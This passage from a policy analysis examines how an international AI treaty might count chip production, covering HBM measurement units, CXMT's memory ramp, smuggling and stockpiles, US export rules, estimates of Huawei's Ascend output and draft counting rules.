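| Bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 8 million | 8 million | 19.2 million |
| DRAM wafers | about 180,000 | about 270,000 | about 270,000 |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 2.27 million | 2.27 million | 8.84 million |

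The wafer figures are rough estimates. Micron's *HBM3E product brief* lists a stack footprint of 11 by 11 mm, so about 500 DRAM dies of that size fit on a wafer. Each die holds 3 GB, which makes 1,500 GB per wafer, or about 1,050 GB if 70% of the dies work. Rubin's figure assumes that HBM4 dies have the same size and yield.

Counting stacks doesn't capture the 50% increase in memory from the B200 to the B300, and it would miss even larger increases in future designs. Nvidia originally planned to give Rubin Ultra, the chip due to follow Rubin, 1 TB of memory in 16 stacks, or 64 GB per stack. That is 2.7 times as much per stack as the B200, and a cap on the number of stacks would allow it.

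Counting gigabytes has the opposite weakness. Micron's 8-layer and 12-layer HBM3E stacks hold 24 GB and 36 GB, but both deliver more than 1.2 terabytes a second. Under a gigabyte cap, a designer could switch from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks and make 50% more chips without reducing the bandwidth of each chip. Because the two stacks are the same height, an inspector couldn't tell them apart by measuring them, so the count would have to rely on electrical tests or on the producer's records of how many dies went into each stack.

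Bandwidth tracks a chip's usefulness more closely than capacity does, but it depends partly on how fast the buyer runs the memory. Micron rates its HBM4 at more than 2.8 terabytes a second per stack, or 22.4 terabytes a second for eight stacks. Nvidia first promised 22 terabytes a second for Rubin, then lowered the figure to 19.2 without changing the chip's capacity or its advertised arithmetic speed, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). If a treaty counted bandwidth, that change would have cut the declared bandwidth by 13% without removing any dies. Samsung's HBM4 normally runs at 11.7 gigabits a second per connection but can reach 13, so a company could also declare the lower speed and use the higher one.

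DRAM wafers come first in the process, so counting them gives the earliest warning, but the number needed for a given amount of memory depends on yield. At a yield of 25%, the memory for a million B300s would take about 770,000 wafers instead of 270,000.

Gigabytes are probably the best single unit, because the manufacturer fixes a stack's capacity when building it, and that capacity reflects how much working DRAM the stack contains. The declaration should also give the number of stacks and their generation, which would reveal a move to faster stacks or stacks with fewer layers. None of the four units reflects the full 3.9-fold increase in arithmetic speed from the B300 to Rubin, though bandwidth comes closest.

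### China's CXMT

CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, is the company most likely to end the three suppliers' dominance. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report of October 28 that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output meets specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said the new memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

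CXMT is still at an early stage. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. In February, Grunewald and Akula's best guess was that China would make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 AI chips with eight stacks each. They called that estimate highly uncertain, and it now looks too high.

SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) project that this will rise to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. That would raise CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028.

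CXMT's share of usable memory would be smaller than its share of wafers. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies pass their wafer test and 70% of the stacks made from them survive, for an overall yield of about 25%. If CXMT kept that yield in 2028 while everyone else had 70%, its 12% of the wafers would produce less than 5% of the gigabytes. Under a wafer quota, CXMT could therefore nearly triple its output just by raising its yield to 70%.

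By 2030 an agreement may need to cover more than the three current suppliers. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could reasonably use about 300,000 wafers a month for HBM by then, ten times as many as at the end of 2026. In its optimistic case, all Chinese makers together would use 600,000. Wang and colleagues' projection implies a world total of roughly 830,000 in 2028, so 600,000 would be a very large addition even at poor yields.

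CXMT has commercial reasons to go more slowly. Ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins than its HBM, and a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits. Wang and colleagues note that CXMT's prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. They expect the Chinese government to push the company towards HBM anyway, because China's AI chip designers are short of it.

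### Separating HBM from ordinary DRAM

HBM and ordinary DRAM start in the same fabs, and manufacturers already move capacity between them. When SK Hynix's HBM4 was late in passing customers' tests in 2026, the company switched some production to server and low-power memory, according to TrendForce. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* reports that ordinary DRAM has also become more profitable than HBM. Suppliers can therefore threaten to make less HBM when they negotiate prices. A cap would make HBM scarcer and more expensive, which would reverse the incentive to make less of it.

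Wang and colleagues put SK Hynix's total DRAM capacity at about 595,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. At the yields used above, moving 1% of those wafers to HBM would supply enough memory for about 390,000 B200s a year. An inspector who knew only the fab's total output would have little chance of noticing the change.

HBM and ordinary DRAM become easier to tell apart when the fab adds through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical connections filled with copper. TSVs need dedicated machines for etching, coating and plating. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) calls the supply of these machines the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, and the industry states HBM capacity as the number of wafers they can handle. Inspectors could list the machines and count the wafers going through them, but they would have to add the top die of each stack, which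 has no TSVs.

After thinning, most HBM wafers have solder bumps on both sides. Ordinary DRAM doesn't need two-sided bumps, so seeing them would be strong evidence that the dies are for HBM.

Stacking requires machines called bonders, which place dies to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. In 2025 the Korean company Hanmi had a near monopoly on bonders for HBM. When it withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix in a dispute over a competitor's order, Patel and colleagues estimated that SK Hynix could have gone only weeks or months before it had to stop shipping its most important products. An agreement could ask bonder makers to report where their machines are and to refuse to service undeclared ones. But other companies are entering the market, and China is developing its own equipment.

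Each extra layer adds a bond that can fail. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, a stack with eight bonds has a yield of 0.99⁸, or 92%, and one with twelve has 89%. Patel and colleagues warn that real yields fall faster, because small errors in flatness add up across layers. Producers will therefore have a lot of genuine scrap, especially from taller stacks, and inspectors would need to check that rejected stacks don't work.

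The final test is the best place for the official count. By then each stack has a known capacity, generation and speed, and the manufacturer could give it a serial number. Stacking may happen at another company (CXMT works with the packager Tongfu), so inspectors would have to follow wafers out of the memory fab. They could also compare the number of finished stacks with the number of base dies bought, because each stack has one base die.

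### Stockpiles and diversion

A finished HBM stack is small, valuable and ready to sell as a separate part. A secret HBM factory would need a DRAM fab and the equipment for all the later steps, so stockpiling and diversion are probably greater risks than secret production.

Buyers can stockpile memory quickly before a limit begins. Grunewald and Akula report that Chinese companies acquired about 7 million of their 13 million stockpiled stacks in the month between the announcement of the American export control of December 2024 and the date it took effect. Before a cap took effect, inspectors would have to record stocks on the day governments announced the agreement and keep buyers from receiving unusually large quantities.

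Diversion is harder to stop once the stacks have left the plant. The 2024 control covered loose stacks but not those already mounted on a chip. Some companies reportedly attached HBM to very simple processors so that Chinese buyers could remove it. Grunewald and Akula noted in February 2026 that SemiAnalysis considered this breach contained because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. But in June, Wang and colleagues said HBM was still reaching China through third countries.

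A count at the memory plant would include these stacks wherever they went, but it would not show whether someone had later moved a stack from one chip to another. If the cap made new HBM scarce enough, companies might recover memory from old or faulty AI chips and could then build more new AI chips than the HBM count implied. Heat and handling damage some stacks, so recovered memory would probably be a small source compared with new production.

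### Replacing HBM with other memory

Designers can replace HBM with slower conventional memory, such as the GDDR7 in Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000. Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory in phones. In September 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a GDDR7 chip for processing prompts. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) describes it as a single-die design that favours arithmetic over memory bandwidth. It uses neither vertical connections nor CoWoS packaging, according to Digital Today, so a count of either HBM or CoWoS would miss it.

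These kinds of memory are scarce too. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reports that Nvidia halved the low-power memory in one of its processor modules because suppliers hadn't allocated enough for 2027. Digital Today describes similar worries about GDDR7, along with speculation that Nvidia might return to HBM for the Rubin CPX, a change that would require redesigning the chip.

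But an HBM cap would relieve that shortage, because manufacturers could use the freed wafers to make ordinary DRAM. For every gigabyte of HBM the cap prevented, they could make about 3 GB of this slower memory from the same silicon.

### Keeping the memory on the logic die

Some AI chips store data in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the logic die. Cerebras's wafer-scale WSE-3, from 2024, has 44 GB of SRAM, while Groq's first chip has about 0.23 GB.

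SRAM takes up far more space than DRAM for the same amount of data. At the central yields, one logic wafer makes about 14 B200s, which together hold about 2,800 GB of HBM. Cerebras makes one processor from a wafer of the same size, and it holds 44 GB of SRAM, about a sixtieth as much. A 70 GB language model would need two of these processors, or about 300 of Groq's first chips, unless some of the data were kept in external memory.

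This limits how many such chips a company can make, since it needs many more logic wafers for the same amount of memory. A count at the logic fab would include those wafers. But the chips are no longer rare. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology at the end of 2025, and TrendForce, in a forecast reposted by the blog richstock, puts demand for Nvidia's version in the hundreds of thousands in 2026, with a target of doubling it in 2027.

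### Rubin Ultra's shrinking memory

Designers can also use less HBM for each unit of computing power, and the current shortage is already pushing them to do so. *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* (Liu and Liu, 2026) reported that Nvidia had tested at least three versions of Rubin Ultra, some with less memory than it had announced. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* gives 192 GB and 256 GB for the smaller versions, down from 1 TB and less than the current Rubin's 288 GB.

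Nvidia hadn't settled Rubin Ultra's memory design in August, when TrendForce listed four combinations of 8 or 12 layers with HBM4 or HBM4E. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that the company was leaning towards 8 layers. TrendForce says some cloud companies are also considering using less HBM in the chips they design themselves.

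Under a fixed limit on gigabytes, cutting the memory in each package from 1 TB to 192 GB would allow 5.3 times as many packages. Computing power would grow by less if the smaller version also has fewer compute dies. The original Rubin Ultra had four, with 256 GB for each. If Nvidia now uses two, a 192 GB version has 96 GB per die, so the same memory supports 2.7 times as many dies as the original design and 1.5 times as many as Rubin, which has 144 GB per die.

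So a gigabyte cap set with the original Rubin Ultra in mind could have allowed between 2.7 and 5.3 times the intended computing power. Nvidia considered these versions because memory was scarce and expensive, even though no government had limited HBM production. A cap would strengthen the incentive to use less memory per unit of computing power.

### What chips with less bandwidth can do

A common reply to these objections is that chips are much less useful without HBM. How true this is depends on whether the chip is used to train a model, process a prompt or generate text.

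A chip is fully used only if it does enough arithmetic with each piece of data it reads from memory. A B300 can do about 560 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and an 8-bit parameter takes up one byte. The chip therefore has to process about 280 tokens together before its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than by reading memory.

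Prompts often contain thousands of tokens, so they usually pass this threshold easily. Text generation often falls short of it, because the model writes one token at a time for each user. If a model has 70 billion 8-bit parameters and uses all of them for every token, the chip has to read 70 GB for each step, so a B300 can write at most 114 tokens a second for one user and an RTX Pro 6000 at most 23. A chip serving many users together can use each read of the parameters for all of them, but it must still read each user's stored conversation separately. Patel and colleagues conclude that bandwidth limits most language-model inference.

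Training on existing text processes tokens in very large batches, so its speed usually depends more on arithmetic and communication between chips than on memory bandwidth. It still needs a lot of memory capacity. Common methods use about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 TB for the same model, which would fill four B300s or twelve RTX Pro 6000s. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, depends much more on bandwidth because the model has to generate a lot of text. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so an HBM shortage would slow some training too.

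However, chips with less bandwidth can still have more of it per unit of arithmetic. Seven RTX Pro 6000s would slightly exceed one B300 in 4-bit arithmetic and have 40% more bandwidth in total. Getting them to work together is difficult because they exchange data over the standard connection for expansion cards instead of Nvidia's much faster links. They also take up more space and use more power.

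An HBM cap would therefore make large-scale text generation slower and more expensive, but not impossible. A company could recover some of the loss by buying more chips and writing better software. The reply is strongest for large models that have to answer quickly, and weakest for prompt processing and conventional training.

### How American law defines HBM

The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024. The rule also applies to South Korean manufacturers because they use American equipment, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains. The rule had to distinguish HBM from other memory without relying on product names.

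The US export control on high-bandwidth memory uses "memory bandwidth density", the bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of the package or stack in square millimetres. The control applies above 2, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, also has a *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, which lets certain companies from the United States and allied countries export memory below 3.3 without a licence if they meet further conditions. CSIS describes 3.3 as the point at which the ban on sales to China begins, which is roughly how the two thresholds work in practice.

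For a stack of 11 by 11 mm, the thresholds correspond to about 240 and 400 GB a second. Micron's HBM3E delivers 1,200 GB a second, far above both, and has a density of about 10 GB a second per mm². A typical GDDR7 chip delivers a little over 100 GB a second from a package of about 170 mm², so its density is below 1 GB a second per mm² and the control doesn't cover it. CSIS reports that officials meant to allow only HBM2, a generation from 2016, and only to buyers who wouldn't use it for AI.

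Bandwidth density can determine what counts as HBM, but it doesn't measure how much HBM there is. Micron's 24 GB and 36 GB stacks have the same bandwidth density, so an agreement would still need to count gigabytes. It would also need to define precisely which area to use when calculating density. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* pointed out that the areas BIS used for existing stacks weren't known, and the calculated density would be lower if a producer could use the area of a larger package around the same memory.

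Exporters using the exception must report it under a separate code, which BIS announced in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). A similar code for all HBM shipments would help inspectors follow stacks from the memory plant to the packager.

A later American rule measures the finished chip's memory bandwidth. In January 2026, BIS (2026) agreed to consider exports to China case by case for chips below a certain processing speed and with less than 6,500 GB a second of "total DRAM bandwidth". The H200, at 4,800, is below that limit and the B300, at 8,000, is above it. This measure includes GDDR7 and LPDDR as well as HBM, so a designer can't avoid it by changing the type of DRAM. The limit doesn't include SRAM, the memory built into the logic die.

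## What each count would have shown about Huawei's AI chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is a hard case for any counting rule. Between 2024 and 2026 it used stockpiled parts, obtained others despite American export controls, and designed one chip around cheaper memory because it couldn't get enough HBM. All figures on its production are outside estimates, mostly from Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so their estimates are not independent.

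### Huawei's parts and output

Huawei's Ascend 910B has one logic die, and the 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two of the same dies. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate that the roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers Huawei bought from TSMC through Sophgo gave it 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C.

The price and the number of dies are consistent. Each die measures about 665 mm², so a wafer would supply about 49 working dies at the defect rate assumed earlier for a strong producer. Huawei would then have needed about 59,000 wafers at $8,400 each, a plausible price for 7 nm when a 3 nm wafer costs about $20,000. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes a lower figure, "more than 2 million" dies, to government officials. The two estimates could differ by as much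 as 900,000 dies, enough for 450,000 910Cs before packaging losses.

Chinese companies gathered about 13 million HBM stacks before the American controls took effect, and Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million chips if none failed in packaging.

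Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If a fifth to a quarter of packages failed, those chips used 2.5 to 3 million dies. The dies from TSMC could therefore have supplied nearly all of Huawei's production for two years.

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 matches the number the *Wall Street Journal* reported Huawei planned to ship. The table breaks the estimate down by chip and memory source. The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies but different memory.

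| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | No HBM; probably similar to LPDDR | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | 1.5 million | | 0.59 | 880,000 |

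Epoch AI calculates the number of 910Cs from the memory left in the stockpile. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 166 million GB at 16 GB per stack. Huawei's production through 2025 used about 122 million GB, including the memory in failed packages. The remaining 45 million GB would make 280,000 working 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks smuggled memory went into some of the 2025 chips and left more of the stockpile for 2026.

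The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are more doubtful. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT expands gradually during the year and that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but it may still be too high. A broker's report summarised in 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) forecasts volume supply of the 950DT only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) says that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the source. If all 240,000 chips were delayed until 2027, Huawei's 2026 total would fall to 1.26 million chips, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

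### Counting HBM

A count at Chinese memory plants in 2026 would cover the HBM in only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, or 16%. Those 240,000 chips provide 14% of Huawei's computing power for the year.

Counting at Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants too would include the stockpile, but would record it when the memory was bought rather than when it was used. Huawei's share of the stacks bought in 2024 was enough for about a million working 910Cs, twice the number of Ascends it shipped that year. An inspector who estimated that year's production from memory purchases would have greatly overestimated it. In 2026 the same method would underestimate production, because the 430,000 910Cs mostly need no new memory. An HBM count would miss the 750,000 950PRs in any year.

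A count of the Korean plants' output would include the newly smuggled memory but would not identify it as Huawei's. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues described a suspected route in which CoAsia, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was selling memory to Faraday, a chip design company. They said Faraday had a packager attach the memory to a cheap 16 nm logic die, which got it past the ban on loose HBM.

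Epoch AI uses the monthly revenue filings of CoAsia and Faraday to estimate how much memory they sold. It treats revenue above each company's usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, divides it by $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80% of the result to Huawei. At an 80% packaging yield, 80,000 950DTs with 96 GB each would need 9.6 million GB. If that were Huawei's 80% share, the two companies' total sales of smuggled HBM would be 12 million GB, worth $180 million.

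This is weak evidence. A company's revenue can rise for legitimate reasons, and the filings don't show what the companies sold or where it ended up. The two companies' revenue later returned to normal, but Patel and colleagues thought smuggling might continue through other companies. The type of memory is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes it was HBM3 or HBM3E, but the April report described CoAsia shipping HBM2E, which is too slow for the 950DT. Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and presents it as a scenario.

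The assumed price also looks too low for 2026. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is a 24 GB stack, that is $167 per gigabyte. At that price, $180 million would buy enough memory for about 7,000 950DTs instead of 80,000. The distributors probably received much less than $4,000 per unit, since the broker's price includes the profits of everyone along the route.

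Huawei's prices also suggest that memory has become expensive. In September it quoted more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The chip has four HBM stacks, which at $4,000 each would make up more than 40% of that price.

The revenue method could also miss a lot of smuggling, because sales through other companies would not appear in CoAsia's or Faraday's accounts. Stan describes packagers in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia making similar decoy processors, which couriers and commuters then carry from Hong Kong into mainland China. Many memory stacks crack or warp when workshops remove them, so even an accurate figure for the memory shipped would overstate how many chips it could supply. The account rests largely on anonymous dealers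 and gives no volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they follow the export rules.

Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find HBM themselves and told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory. If customers supply the memory, inspectors who checked only Huawei's purchases would miss it.

### Counting wafers at SMIC

A wafer count at SMIC would have missed the 2.9 million dies from TSMC. In October 2025, a year after TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, the research firm TechInsights reported finding some of those dies in several 910Cs, alongside older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A few samples can't show what share of all 910Cs used TSMC dies, but they confirm that Huawei was drawing on its stockpile.

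A count at SMIC could also have overstated Huawei's output as SMIC expanded. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 with enough HBM for all the available logic, 370,000 more than it shipped. For 2026, they expected enough logic for more than 5 million 910Cs but enough Chinese HBM for only about 300,000. A cap on SMIC's wafers would have reduced the number of finished chips only if it had been very strict.

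SMIC's total also shows little about AI because Ascend dies use a small share of its capacity. At the yield assumed earlier for a weak producer, one wafer supplies logic for 24 Ascend 950s, so making 1.07 million of them would take about 56,000 wafers at an 80% packaging yield. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to grow from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month during 2026, or roughly 630,000 wafers over the year. The 950s would use about 9% of that capacity.

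Huawei is also equipping its own fabs. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these fabs' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026, so a rule that named only SMIC could miss much of China's advanced logic chip production.

### Counting dies at TSMC

A die count at TSMC would have included all 2.9 million dies if the rule covered 7 nm processes, but none if it covered only 5 nm and below.

The records would have listed the dies under Sophgo's name. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after a teardown of a Huawei 910B found a die that matched one Sophgo had ordered. The dies had already been sold by then. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

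A limit on all Chinese customers would have covered the dies that Sophgo ordered, even if nobody knew that Huawei was the buyer, because Sophgo is based in Xiamen. A limit on Huawei alone would have missed them. Sophgo may not have been the only intermediary. In 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting server processors and networking chips from TSMC through shell companies.

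Inspectors would have had to count these dies before they left Taiwan. TrendForce (2024) cites industry sources who said that third parties ordered the dies and shipped them to China, where other companies separated and packaged them. A count at TSMC's packaging lines would have missed them.

### Counting finished packages

A count at final test would have come closest to Huawei's actual output. It would have shown about 507,000 chips in 2024, 805,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, regardless of where or when other companies had made the parts. But the inspectors' list would have to include every packaging plant. The rule would also have to cover chips without HBM, or the count would miss half of the 2026 total.

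Counting packages as they entered the line, rather than after testing, would overstate Huawei's output by a quarter to a third. CSIS reports that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging in early 2025, while Epoch AI assumes 80%. At those yields, Huawei would have to start between 1.9 and 2 million packages to get 1.5 million working chips.

The smugglers' decoys would also cause double counting. Each one packages a logic die with HBM, so a packager abroad might declare it as an AI chip, and its memory would later appear again in one of Huawei's packages. Weighting packages by computing power would remove most of this double counting, because the decoys' processors are too weak to add much to the total.

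### Comparing Huawei with Nvidia

Weighting affects the comparison with Nvidia much more. The next table shows Huawei's expected 2026 output as a share of Nvidia's in six units. It counts only parts in finished chips and assumes each Nvidia chip has two 800 mm² dies and 288 GB of HBM, like the B300 and Rubin.

| Unit | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
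| Logic dies | 3 million | 11.8 million | 25% |
| Area of logic dies | 1,430 m² | 9,440 m² | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 3.9 million | about 68 million | 6% |
| HBM, in gigabytes | 86 million | 1,700 million | 5% |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | about 23 million | 3.8% |

Counting packages without weighting them by computing power overstates Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's by a factor of about 6.6, because the average Nvidia chip is equivalent to about 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei chip to 0.59. These are rough estimates, but Epoch AI puts Huawei's share at no more than 6% even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

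The HBM figure is close to the right answer only because two errors partly cancel. It leaves out the 950PR, which accounts for 43% of Huawei's computing power, but it overcounts Huawei's other chips, which do less arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM than Nvidia's.

A chip's weight depends on which number format is used to measure its speed. The 910C can't natively do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. A treaty that counted only 8-bit floating-point speed would give the 910C a weight of zero. Its weight of 0.79 under the 16-bit comparison overstates its usefulness. According to CSIS, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when running models. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, which probably explains part of the difference.

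Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of its 910C chips and has almost twice the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, but Patel and colleagues calculate that it uses 4.1 times as much power. Huawei would therefore fare better than Nvidia under a cap on the number of server systems, but worse under a cap on packages.

### How the memory gap could mislead by 2028

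Epoch AI also projects what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM, leaving out stockpiles, smuggling and chips with other memory. On that basis, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia's lead in total computing power, which narrows from almost 200-fold to about 100-fold.

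A memory count would greatly overstate how fast Huawei was catching up with Nvidia. Huawei's HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's to 9%, but its computing power only from about 0.5% to 1%. If an agreement gave both companies the same number of gigabytes of HBM in 2028, Nvidia could produce nine times as much computing power from its share.

The fall from 73 to 11 also overstates how much Huawei's supply would improve. With stockpiled and smuggled memory included, Nvidia's 2026 lead in HBM is only about 20-fold. Part of the growth in Chinese HBM would replace a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026.

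Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese plants supply to it in 2028. Huawei would then have about as much HBM as Nvidia but only 11% of Nvidia's computing power. Epoch AI calls this case implausible, and the smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte.

The ninefold lead depends heavily on Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia has not finished designing. Epoch AI assumes the chip will have 256 GB of memory. If Nvidia restored the original 1 TB without making the chip faster, its lead per gigabyte would be only a little over twofold, and an HBM count would be much less misleading. Nvidia and Huawei get almost the same bandwidth from each gigabyte in 2026, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in bandwidth per gigabyte to reach only 2.9-fold by 2028. An HBM count would therefore be a better guide to how fast the two companies'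 chips can generate text than to how much arithmetic they can do.

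## Writing the counting rule and checking declarations against each other

Published proposals for AI treaties contain little detail on how to count chip production. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft. A technical body would monitor the production of HBM and logic chips, then testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

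A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could also limit "total annual production of AI chips". The limit is meant to stop a country from building up chips or factories and then leaving the treaty, while still letting owners replace old chips. The wording suggests a count of finished chips, but it doesn't specify whether the limit applies to their number or their computing power. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip, the list of plants and the monitoring methods to a future annex.

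Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found production caps in only two. These are MIRI's draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for the largest training runs. Six of the eight would track chip production, and three would inspect fabs. By the paper's classification, neither proposal with a cap includes fab inspections, although MIRI's annex could add them.

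The other proposals are more specific about monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) would require important plants to register and firms to document every transfer of components. Inspectors would check each fab's claimed capacity and audit its inventory. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) identifies ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's fabs as the main choke points. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking random samples of finished chips from manufacture to destruction. It also discusses a cap on the computing power any one actor owns, which would require counting installed chips instead of new ones. None of these three papers proposes a production cap, so none needs to specify which manufacturing step to limit.

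### Drafting choices for a package-based rule

The choices below are for a rule that counts finished packages, since that count came closest to Huawei's actual output.

Negotiators first have to decide when a chip counts as produced. Passing the final test is a good moment, because the tester has just measured the chip's speed. But a company near its limit could leave packages untested until January, or send them for testing in a country outside the agreement. The rule should also count any package that leaves the declared plants or is still untested after a fixed time. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks for Nvidia's chips, so 90 days would allow for ordinary delays.

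The next choice is the unit. MIRI's draft defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a "Total Processing Performance" of 15,824. The second figure is the chip's dense operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The definition doesn't specify which number format to use, so Nvidia's Rubin could count as either 4.0 or 8.8 H100-equivalents. A designer under a cap would choose 4.0, so the rule should use the highest result across formats.

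The counting rule also needs a minimum chip speed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their draft avoids the problem in data centres by limiting the total computing power of a cluster, but a factory inspector doesn't know which cluster a chip will join. A minimum of 0.1 H100-equivalents would include Nvidia's H20, at about 0.15, and probably many gaming cards. A minimum of 0.5 would leave out the gaming cards, but Huawei could exempt its Ascend 950PR, at 0.51, by making it slightly slower.

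The company that runs the final test should make the official declaration. If the designer and the packager also declared the same chips separately, anyone hiding output would need all three companies to agree on false numbers. The US foundry due diligence rule already relies similarly on packagers' statements.

Deciding whose quota a chip uses is harder. If each country had a quota for chips tested on its territory, a designer could escape a full quota in Taiwan by moving its testing to Malaysia. Counting chips against the quota of the designer's home country would prevent this, but the United States would then be responsible for chips made in Taiwanese plants. China would also probably refuse to let Taiwan sign as a state. MIRI's draft cites a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)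 under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

Several smaller categories could become loopholes:

- **Scrap.** A failed package should count as zero only after inspectors have confirmed the failure and watched its destruction.
- **Samples.** Designers send working chips to customers before a product goes on sale. Exempting 1% of output as samples would let through 59,000 of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, so samples should count in full.
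- **Imported parts.** A package should count where it passes its test, wherever its dies and memory came from. The exporting country shouldn't count the parts as chips, or the same chip would appear twice.
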